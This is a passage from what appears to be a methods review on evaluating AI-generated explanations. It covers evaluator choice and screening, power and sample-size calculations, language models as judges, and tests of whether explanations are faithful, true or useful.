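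Another option is to collect ratings and comparisons separately and combine them afterwards, as Zhao and colleagues did. They let the comparisons decide the order of the paintings and used the ratings to give the scale a meaning. For each category and aspect, they picked three to six paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. These anchor paintings kept the scores from drifting during the calculation. The researchers then converted each painting's comparison score $q$ into a score from 1 to 5:

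$$s = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq + b)}}$$

They chose $a$ and $b$ so that the anchor paintings got scores close to their ratings. Suppose one anchor has $q = 0$ and an average rating of 3, and another has $q = 1$ and an average rating of 4. Then $b = 0$ and $a = 1.10$, and a painting with $q = -1.5$ gets a score of about 1.6. This solves the problem that comparison scores have no zero, but only if the anchors' ratings are sound.

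Zhao and colleagues point out that two ways of calculating $q$ led to almost identical scores. Without the anchors, the average gap between the two sets of scores was 0.28 points instead of 0.16. The close agreement between the calculations shows that the result hardly depends on the formula, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, because both calculations used the same judgments and anchors. The method also needs some texts that evaluators agree about. A researcher might struggle to find any among explanations like ECQA's, because evaluators could barely agree on whether those were acceptable.

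In a simpler hybrid for two systems, the evaluator judges whether one explanation is acceptable before seeing the other. The page then locks that answer and adds the other system's explanation, and the evaluator chooses the better one. With 250 items and four evaluators per item, two evaluators would start with A's explanation and two with B's. The study would collect 1,000 choices in total and 500 acceptability judgments per system, and nobody would read more text than in an ordinary comparison. Evaluators may be reluctant to reject an explanation they have just accepted, but the researchers can measure this by comparing A's win rate among those who started with A and those who started with B.

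## Choosing evaluators and the number of judgments

The hybrid design above would produce 1,000 choices between two systems' explanations. Whether that is enough depends on how much the systems differ in quality. Who makes the choices also matters, because experts and laypeople can disagree about the same texts.

### Experts, crowdworkers and intended readers

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of answer to 20 questions that people had asked about two prediction programs, one for credit applications and one for diabetes risk. An older dialogue system had answered each question by filling in a template. An OpenAI model answered the same questions from the same information (the paper names both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated both kinds of answer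 from 1 to 5.

| Attribute (mean rating) | Experts, template | Experts, model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. But the experts thought them less factual, while the lay evaluators thought them slightly more factual. Only the experts' difference in factuality is statistically significant (for the lay evaluators, $p = 0.42$).

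The two groups gave the model's answers almost the same score for factual correctness, although Feustel and colleagues had expected fluent prose to mislead laypeople. Laypeople rated the templates nearly a full point lower than the other group did. They may have taken stiff, technical wording as a sign of error, and the researchers acknowledge that some templates were poorly polished.

About half of the experts' gap comes from one type of explanation, based on bar charts of how much each input contributed to the prediction. The model sometimes misread which direction was good, and the experts rated its answers here 2.35 for factual correctness, against 4.55 for the templates. The laypeople also rated the templates as more factual here, 3.91 to 3.29, though this difference is not statistically significant. When asked which answer they preferred overall, they still favored the model's.

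The study is good evidence that experts and laypeople can differ, but it doesn't reliably show by how much. Agreement on factual correctness was very low, with an alpha of 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, even though the researchers calculated it from only the three evaluators in each group who agreed most. Some charts also failed to appear on screen, and only seven of the 20 people completed every rating.

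Crowdworkers are usually laypeople with an incentive to work quickly. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares their judgments of supportive conversations with those of experts. In 48% of the conversations where the typical expert called a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Atul Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reanalyzes ratings of 16 summarization systems by three experts and five crowdworkers. Relative to the real differences between systems, the crowdworkers disagreed twice as much as the experts about which systems were better, and their ratings barely distinguished the systems.

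Experts can fill a gap in an explanation without noticing it, so they may be poor judges of whether a beginner could follow it. If a study claims that explanations are clear to schoolchildren, then schoolchildren should rate the clarity and a teacher should check the facts, since readers usually can't do both. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), for example, people gave the highest ratings to a type of explanation whose claims about their preferences and how the recommender worked could not have been correct, although its lead over the next three types was small.

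### Testing and removing evaluators

Researchers usually screen online evaluators with a qualification test before the study and attention checks during it. Wiegreffe and colleagues used exams. Brassard and colleagues used a test followed by trial rounds, then hand-picked 28 people to rate commonsense explanations. They also used the trial rounds to fix unclear guidelines.

Screening crowdworkers doesn't always work. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short hotel advertisements written by a language model. They recruited native speakers with good approval rates, ran three pilots and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. One check was an advertisement for a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed, and company experts who examined a sample of the marked errors found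 that slightly over half were not errors. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for subjective tasks with long texts. Most explanations are shorter than a hotel description, so the problem may be milder for them.

Attention checks can also be too easy to pass by luck. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three checks in each batch of 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two. If the checks were yes-or-no questions, someone clicking at random would pass half the time. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, the chance would be about 5%.

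The same study banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged people who copied text from the page. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models when writing text. Researchers know less about how many use the models to choose between texts, but anyone who commissions gold references or written comments online should expect a model to write some of them.

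Removing evaluators because they disagree with the others is riskier. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of how long everyday situations last, used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence and discarded all the answers of the least competent one, repeating this for each batch until alpha reached 0.6. The model infers competence largely from agreement with other workers, so the final alpha mostly reflects the stopping rule. Removing workers this way may be defensible for questions with a right answer, but there is often no right answer to whether an explanation is good enough.

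In the earlier invented example, one evaluator rejected explanations that only restate the answer and accepted two of the ten explanations, while the other two evaluators accepted the same six. Removing the strict evaluator would raise alpha from 0.48 to 1 and the share of explanations that everyone accepts from 20% to 60%, although the explanations would be no better.

Low agreement can still be a reason to look more closely at an evaluator's answers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which collected judgments of comments about immigration, dropped a candidate who passed the attention checks but whose agreement with the others was barely above chance on one of the two questions. This person was evidently reading the comments and may have had a different view of them. It is safer to exclude people for failing checks with an obvious answer, such as rating an explanation copied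 from another item, or for answering faster than anyone could read. Researchers should fix these rules in advance and report the results with and without the excluded evaluators.

### How many comparisons

The number of judgments a study needs depends on the smallest difference it should be able to detect. Suppose evaluators really prefer system A in a share $p$ of comparisons. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the study's power) while accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The required number of independent judgments, leaving out ties, is

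$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is 1.399 and the bottom is 0.05, so $n$ is 783. For a win rate of 60%, $n$ is 194, so halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed.

Judgments of the same item aren't independent. If system A's explanation of an item is nonsense, three evaluators will probably all choose B's, and the third choice adds little to the first two. With $m$ judgments per item and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the researcher has to multiply the total by

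$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With three judgments per item and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is 1.6. Krippendorff's alpha for the choices is a reasonable estimate of $\rho$.

| True win rate | Independent judgments | Judgments at three per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 7,840 | about 2,610 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,253 | 418 |
| 60% | 194 | 310 | 104 |
| 70% | 47 | 75 | 25 |

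If a fifth of the comparisons end in ties, these numbers must rise by another quarter. The hybrid design, with four judgments on each of 250 items, has a factor of 1.9, so its 1,000 choices are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. That is enough to detect a win rate of about 56%.

### The same calculation for ratings

For a difference $\Delta$ between two mean ratings, the number of independent ratings needed for each system is

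$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.842)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes 393 ratings per system. With three ratings per explanation and a correlation of 0.3, it takes 628, or 210 explanations from each system. If both systems explain the same items, hard items tend to lower both scores, and an analysis of the differences within items needs fewer ratings.

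If ratings follow a normal curve, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations corresponds to a win rate of about 55.6%, which takes 619 comparisons to detect. That is fewer than the 786 ratings needed for the two systems, but evaluators have to read 1,238 texts instead of 786. Comparisons need more reading here because a choice doesn't show how much better the winner was. The calculation assumes that seeing both texts doesn't make people's judgments more precise. If it does, comparisons will need less reading.

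Many studies have been too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 rating experiments from a 2019 conference on language technology. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, most often with three ratings per item. The researchers used larger datasets to estimate how much items and evaluators typically vary, then simulated studies of this size. In the more typical, high-variance setting, the studies had adequate power only if the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale's range, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) gives similar estimates for summaries. When two systems differed by 1 to 2 points on an automatic overlap score, human evaluation of 100 texts had a power of about 20%, and 500 texts raised it only to about 50%.

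### More items or more evaluators per item

The same factor shows how to divide a fixed number of judgments. With 750 judgments and a correlation of 0.3:

| Judgments per item | Items | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 750 |
| 3 | 250 | 469 |
| 5 | 150 | 341 |
| 10 | 75 | 203 |

Judging a new item adds information about how the systems do on other questions, whereas a second judgment of the same item partly repeats the first. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to translations. They drew many simulated studies from these data and checked how often the ranking in a second study agreed with every significant difference in the first. For the same number of ratings, rating each text once gave more stable rankings than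 rating half as many texts twice. They recommend giving evaluators equal workloads and having the same person judge all the systems' outputs for an item, which a pairwise comparison of two systems does automatically. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* likewise found more statistical power when each evaluator had a separate set of documents.

However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than spreading the same budget over more items. That study scores models' responses against people's, which first requires establishing how people respond to each item. Card and colleagues also recommend more workers per item, but as part of a larger study rather than within the same budget.

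Cost can also change the answer, because a new item may need a new gold reference. If an item costs $c_1$ to prepare and each judgment costs $c_2$, the best number of judgments per item is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If a reference costs $1.50 to write, each judgment costs $0.12, and judgments of the same item have a correlation of 0.3, it is best to collect about five judgments per item. If the references already exist, one per item is best. Researchers can't measure agreement with only one judgment per item, so they should have several people judge a subset of the items.

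### What large preference datasets show

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this kind of calculation to existing votes on chatbots from Chatbot Arena, where people write their own requests, and MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of requests. Lee dropped ties and measured how far the win rate for each pair of models was from 50%. The next table shows the number of judgments needed for 90% power. It covers 34 pairs from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and 15 from MT-Bench.

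| Pairs of models | Chatbot Arena, distance from 50% | Judgments needed | MT-Bench, distance from 50% | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest tenth (upper limit) | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |
| Closest quarter (upper limit) | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
| Median | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |

In Chatbot Arena, six of the 34 pairs were within 10 points of 50%, and a typical pair among those six would need 506 judgments. The share of pairs this close was 14% in a collection of image comparisons and 41% in a collection of computer code comparisons.

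Half of the Arena pairs in the table need 26 judgments or fewer, which doesn't support Lee's claim in the summary that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than researchers typically collect. The MT-Bench margins are smaller in every row, although Lee writes that fixed requests lead to larger margins. Preferences did vary less from request to request in MT-Bench, by a factor of about 1.5. Lee's conclusion that close pairs need hundreds or thousands of judgments is more secure, and researchers comparing two versions of the same system will usually have a close pair.

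Lee also proves that if a system's advantage is spread evenly over all kinds of request, no method of choosing requests will greatly reduce the number of judgments needed. Focusing on some kinds helps only if the advantage is concentrated in them.

Lee recommends planning a study with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In the paper's example, a system wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies a full study of 731. But a pilot this small is a poor guide to sample size, because the 95% interval around 56% runs from 42% to 70%, and a true win rate of 70% would need only about 66 judgments. It is better to calculate the sample size from the difference that would matter in practice, and to use the pilot to estimate ties and correlations and find confusing questions.

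### Items and evaluators as samples

The factor of 1.6 corrects for repeated judgments of an item, but judgments by the same evaluator are related too. An evaluator who likes short explanations will favor the terser system on item after item. A mixed model includes both effects:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{1 - P(\text{A wins})} = d + u_i + v_j$$

Here $d$ is system A's overall advantage, $u_i$ is how much item $i$ favors A, and $v_j$ is how much evaluator $j$ favors A. The model treats the items and evaluators as random samples from larger groups because the researcher wants a conclusion that holds for other items and evaluators. For ratings, the ordinal model described earlier can include the same kinds of terms.

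*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* simulated what can happen without this step, using equally good systems, 100 documents and three ratings per summary. An ordinary t-test should find a false difference 5% of the time, but it found one about 40% of the time when the same three evaluators rated everything. With 60 evaluators, the error rate was still about 8%.

Adding items can't remove the error that comes from having few evaluators. Suppose system A's win rate varies between evaluators with a standard deviation of 10 points. With three evaluators, the average has a standard error of at least $10/\sqrt{3} = 5.8$ points, however many items they judge. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.8 points, so at least 32 evaluators are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found that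 larger budgets are necessary when the analysis tracks evaluators across items. On a dataset of toxic comments, the best number of ratings per item rose from 9 to 20.

A mixed model can't estimate the variation between evaluators well from only three of them. If each evaluator judges a separate set of items, a simple alternative is to calculate each person's win rate for system A and test whether the average of these rates differs from 50%. Researchers who can hire only three experts can still report what those three preferred, but they shouldn't claim that experts in general would agree.

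### Testing several attributes

If the systems don't differ and the tests are independent, a study that tests seven attributes at the 5% level has about a 30% chance ($1 - 0.95^7$) of at least one false finding. Attribute ratings usually correlate, which lowers the risk somewhat.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with seven attributes, each needs a p-value below 0.0071. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and can find more significant differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70. Four attributes would be significant without correction, one with Bonferroni and two with Holm.

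Detecting a win rate of 55% at the stricter 0.0071 level takes about 1,240 independent judgments instead of 783. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by naming one main question in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, as Lee also warns. To support a claim of parity, researchers must first define the smallest difference that matters, then show that any difference is smaller than that.

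Suppose a win rate between 45% and 55% counts as parity. An equivalence test then consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a win rate of 45% or less and one to rule out 55% or more. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. If the systems really are equal, the test has 80% power with about 857 independent judgments.

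In the second round, for example, GPT-3 tied with the ECQA references. Evaluators preferred GPT-3 in 45.7% of 750 judgments and ECQA in 44.5%, so GPT-3 won 50.7% of about 676 decisive judgments. With an alpha of 0.4 and three judgments per item, the factor is 1.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 376 independent judgments. The 90% interval runs from 46.4% to 54.9%, just inside the limits. With limits of 47% and 53%, the result would fail the test.

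Even the first result is doubtful, because the calculation ignores differences between evaluators and nobody set the limits in advance. The result also covers only preferences, and GPT-3 clearly led when evaluators rated each explanation separately.

### Language models as evaluators

A language model can supply thousands of judgments cheaply, so researchers have tested whether one can replace some or all human evaluators. Brassard and colleagues did this with the 3,500 explanations in their dataset, each rated by five people on eight criteria. When they replaced one randomly chosen person's ratings with a model's, agreement (measured by alpha) stayed the same or rose on most criteria for three of the four main models. By this measure, those three models generally agreed with the other evaluators at least as well as the person they replaced.

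The models were less successful at reproducing the majority verdict. GPT-4o did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.72. The highest correlation for any model was 0.93 on whether an explanation contrasted the answers, but 0.54 on whether it contained unnecessary information. Adding a model as an evaluator helped slightly when there were only one or two people. Two people and a model had a correlation of 0.83 with the five-person majority, compared with 0.89 for three people. This comparison favors the third person, whose own ratings helped determine the majority. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

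*AltRA-Test* (2026) provides a way to test whether a newer model can replace a human evaluator. The test uses three human judgments per item, and the paper recommends at least 100 items. Across 20 datasets, models that passed with 300 items had usually also passed with about 100.

The choice between single scores and paired judgments also matters when models are the evaluators. In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) gave five models 403 pairs of chatbot responses, with only one response in each pair using the user's history properly. When the models scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the better one got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs. When they saw both together, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time. But 35.9% of the pairs had tied scores, so separate scoring put the wrong response ahead in only about 1%. Splitting the ties evenly would raise the 63.0% to 81%,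 making the advantage of pairing much smaller. Liu and colleagues caution that success with pairs doesn't show that a model can judge a single response.

Atul Anand found a larger advantage in how consistently models separate systems. The study measures reliability as the share of variation in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them, not noise or the tastes of particular models. With one model as the evaluator, the highest reliability that any number of items could achieve is

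$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance due to evaluators favoring different systems. For single scores on MT-Bench requests, this limit was 0.60 with a panel of nine models and 0.80 with the six current ones. For pairwise comparisons it was 0.99, though only 11 systems contributed to that estimate. The models also had a position bias, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

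Language models can be highly reliable and still judge differently from people. In the study of recommendation explanations, models disagreed with one another much less than people did but preferred a different type of explanation. Both tended to rate longer texts higher, with correlations between length and rating of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Brassard and colleagues recommend using models during development and for filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

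## What neither design shows: truth, faithfulness and usefulness

Rating scales and pairwise comparisons both measure evaluators' impressions of an explanation. Adding evaluators makes the average impression more precise, but the explanation may still be false, misdescribe how the model reached its answer, or help nobody. Researchers have tested how often impressions are wrong in each of these ways.

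### Claims that evaluators cannot check

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (September 2026) used a program that recommends films by following links between people, films and their features. For example, it might recommend *Dark Water* to a user who has watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas. A language model then wrote explanations of the recommendations from five prompts. The baseline prompt contained the link that the program had followed, which was the real reason for the recommendation. The other four left it out. Three of them listed films the user had watched. The fourth listed no films either, so the model made up a viewing history or a favorite genre.

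Each of 216 participants rated eight explanations, all from one prompt, on six statements such as "I am satisfied with the explanation" and "The explanation increases the transparency of the system".

| What the prompt contained | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The real reason for the recommendation | 3.12 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 |
| Viewing history, with a lay reader in mind | 3.49 |
| Viewing history, with a lay reader and transparency in mind | 3.57 |
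| No facts about the user or the program, with a lay reader and transparency in mind | 3.63 |

The only explanations based on the program's real reason for choosing the film came last. In the other four groups, anything the model wrote about that reason was a guess.

The baseline explanations were also much the shortest, at about 28 words in a single sentence, so this result doesn't prove that people prefer made-up reasons. Ratings rose with word count and, more surprisingly, with reading difficulty, so length and density may account for much of the gap. Researchers could test this by comparing true and invented explanations of the same length. The participants were also judging recommendations made for someone else, so they couldn't spot an invented viewing history as the real user would. But real users can't see how the program works either, so they would be no better at spotting invented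 claims about it.

A confident tone can also make errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarize news, describe products and give practical instructions, using hidden prompts to make them sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers carefully marked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and more in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones.

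The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts whose prompt didn't mention tone, but the crowdworkers found more. The researchers suggest that the cautious texts really had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers apparently took hesitation as a sign of error. One weakness is that the people who supplied the "true" error rates had also proposed the hypothesis, and tone is hard to hide from a reader.

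In another part of the study, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts and a different group rated the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may not have noticed the factual errors, or may have noticed but not cared much. Either way, the overall rating is a poor guide to accuracy.

Evaluators who can check a text do better, but they still miss many errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. All 12 tried code from at least one answer and seven looked up unfamiliar terms, but they failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven participants said ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had convinced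 them.

The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. The second figure depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong. If most were, then most of the preferred ones would be wrong even if the programmers had chosen at random. They favored the human answers overall and rated them as more correct (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21), so their preferences contained some information about correctness. But they could also tell which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, which may have influenced them. The version of ChatGPT in that study is long out of date, but newer models write at least as fluently, and their mistakes may be harder to spot.

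### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation can be true and still misdescribe the model. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca.

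An evaluator who sees only the first answer cannot discover this. The same limitation explains how evaluators could rate GPT-3's explanations as equally acceptable whether or not GPT-3 could answer the question.

Chen and colleagues turned the example into a test of what they call counterfactual simulatability:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes up to ten changed versions of the question, called counterfactuals.
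3. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and decide which answer they imply for each changed question. They can also decide that no answer follows.
4. The researchers put the changed questions to the model and compare its answers with the people's predictions.

If $C^*$ is the set of changed questions for which people could predict an answer, $h(x')$ is their prediction for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer, then

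$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of questions in } C^* \text{ with } h(x') = o(x')}{|C^*|}$$

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. The changed questions ask whether sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies a yes for the three birds and nothing for bats. If the model then says yes for sparrows and no for penguins and ostriches, the precision is 1/3. An accuracy test would find nothing wrong because all of the model's answers are correct, but the explanation leads people to expect different answers for penguins and ostriches.

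A second measure, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$. It is high if the explanation allows predictions about many different questions. GPT-3's explanation in the job item would be hard to test this way because it implies almost nothing about any other question.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. For GPT-3.5, both figures were about 77%. Guessing would give 50%. The test can detect grossly inaccurate explanations. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

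People also rated how plausible the explanations were, and these ratings were almost unrelated to precision (a correlation of 0.01). Noise in the precision scores could be hiding a relationship. Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't be the reason, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39, but that figure reflects only noise in the plausibility ratings. People could predict an answer for about 59% of the changed questions, or roughly six per explanation. With six questions, the measured precision of an explanation whose true precision is 80% has a standard error of 16 points, which would hide a moderate relationship. The result doesn't support using plausibility ratings as a substitute for a faithfulness test, but it doesn't establish that the two are unrelated.

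Precision also needs a baseline without explanations, since people might predict the model's answers quite well without them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added one. Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered StrategyQA questions, first after seeing only its answer to the original question, then after also seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance or a second look at the question could produce a gain this small, so Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve predictions is too strong.

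They also had language models make the predictions. The explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from the models guessing more often, since they could decline to predict. On the yes-or-no questions that people judged, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A study that used only models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

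Newer results are mixed even when models make the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models on five predictors, ranging from a small Google model to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper notes that Mayne and colleagues found a benefit earlier in 2026, possibly because they used different tasks. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that rewriting explanations to be more fluent doesn't reliably make them more useful for prediction, although evaluators tend to reward fluency.

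These studies mostly use questions with short answers. A model can summarize a document in many acceptable ways, so nobody could predict its exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore checks whether the model's output contains the pieces of information that a reader would expect.

An explanation can help readers predict a model's answers without being faithful. If an explanation says that monkeys live for about 20 years and people for about 80, a reader can use those facts to correctly answer a related question. If the model usually answers correctly, the reader's prediction will usually match its answer, even if the model never used those facts. Researchers can test for this by giving another group an explanation of the same answer written by a person. If the human-written explanation improves predictions just as much, the benefit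 comes from the facts and not from insight into the model.

### Whether an explanation helps with the task

Readers may feel that an explanation has helped when it hasn't. Hong and Roth's volunteers became only two points more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They would probably have given the explanations good ratings. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

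Participants in that study had to predict the model's behavior. More often, people want an explanation to help them answer a question or make a decision of their own. The evidence that ratings predict this kind of usefulness is weak.

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) measured how useful explanations were to a program. Two versions of GPT-2 generated explanations for questions from ECQA, and a second program, BERT, used them to choose the answers. Three of the researchers rated a sample of the explanations and found valid reasoning in 28.5% of those from one version and 10.7% of those from the other. BERT answered 46.0% of the questions correctly with explanations from the better-rated version and 46.8% with those from the other.

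The ratings did not predict which explanations would help BERT, but BERT's performance is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps a person. The raters found valid reasoning in only 49% of the human-written explanations, yet BERT answered 94.5% of the questions correctly when given them. The wording of those explanations probably revealed the answer. A program trained on thousands of similar texts can learn such clues, but a person reading one explanation needs the reasoning to make sense.

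In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's explanation and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They chose StrategyQA and the multiple-choice dataset OBQA because people already do better than the models on easier datasets such as CommonsenseQA and have little to learn from the explanations.

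| People's answers | Researchers' label | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Right before and after | Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |
| Wrong after | Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |

The last row combines people who were wrong all along with people who were right until they read the explanation, so these figures don't show whether the explanations helped overall. On StrategyQA, people were right 65% of the time after reading the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 8 points if the explanations misled people on 10% of the questions, but fell by about 7 if they misled people on 25%. Researchers who use this design should report all four combinations of right and wrong answers before and after reading the explanation.

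The models also answered only 57% to 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, so many of the explanations supported a wrong answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided this by supplying the correct answer, but their design can't show how often explanations mislead readers, so both kinds of test are worth running.

Joshi and colleagues also had people rate the StrategyQA explanations on eight properties, including grammar, factual accuracy and new information. No single property or pair was enough to predict usefulness. The best combination, of six properties, was associated with only about 15% higher odds of usefulness (log odds 0.139). Similarity to the gold reference was almost unrelated to usefulness on both datasets. A study that rewards explanations for resembling the reference is therefore unlikely to select the ones that help people most.

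In a further test, people read the explanation of the original question and then answered new ones. For example, an explanation gave the areas of the Kremlin and Disneyland to show that the first would fit inside the second, and the new question asked whether the Kremlin is bigger. Explanations that had been useful for the original question helped with new ones, and unhelpful ones misled people again. An advantage of this design is that readers have to understand the reason and can't succeed by copying the answer that the explanation supports.

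### Splitting a preference into attributes

One possible remedy is to ask about truth, completeness and other attributes separately, as Li, Ganti and colleagues recommend in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025). They took existing votes on pairs of chatbot responses to mathematical, logical and general reasoning questions and had three language models score the responses on 12 attributes. They then trained a program to predict the votes from the scores and measured how much each attribute contributed to the predictions. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were the largest contributors in most of the tests.

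Different tasks may explain why Hosking and colleagues found, by contrast, that factual errors had little effect on overall ratings. A wrong result in a math problem is easier to notice than a false statement in a product description. The correctness scores in the newer study also come mostly from language models, which may score a convincing text highly for the same reasons that people vote for it. Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right whether or not the text is true, so scores for plausibility and correctness probably rise and fall together. If so, it is hard to separate their effects on people's votes with this method.

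The results also depend on which model supplies the scores. On MT-Bench, conciseness counted against a response when the scores came from GPT-4o, but in its favor when they came from Gemini or OLMo, an open model. The only human scores came from the paper's three lead authors, who scored the attributes for a sample of the responses. The study is therefore better evidence about what predicts votes than about what voters check.

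Separate scores are still useful for diagnosis. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 ranked above GPT-4 for arithmetic accuracy and for not contradicting itself, which the overall ranking didn't show. A developer can use the same approach to find out that a system repeats itself or leaves out steps, because these faults are visible in the text.

Splitting the question into separate attributes is less reliable for judging truth. Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different request. Evaluators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors and internal contradictions in them, although a mismatch with the request causes neither. Once they had decided that a response was bad, they apparently expected to find other faults. Splitting the question can't remove this influence, and it gives evaluators no new information about the facts or the model. A correctness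 score is of little use unless the evaluator has the knowledge or the time to check.

### When the reader's opinion is enough

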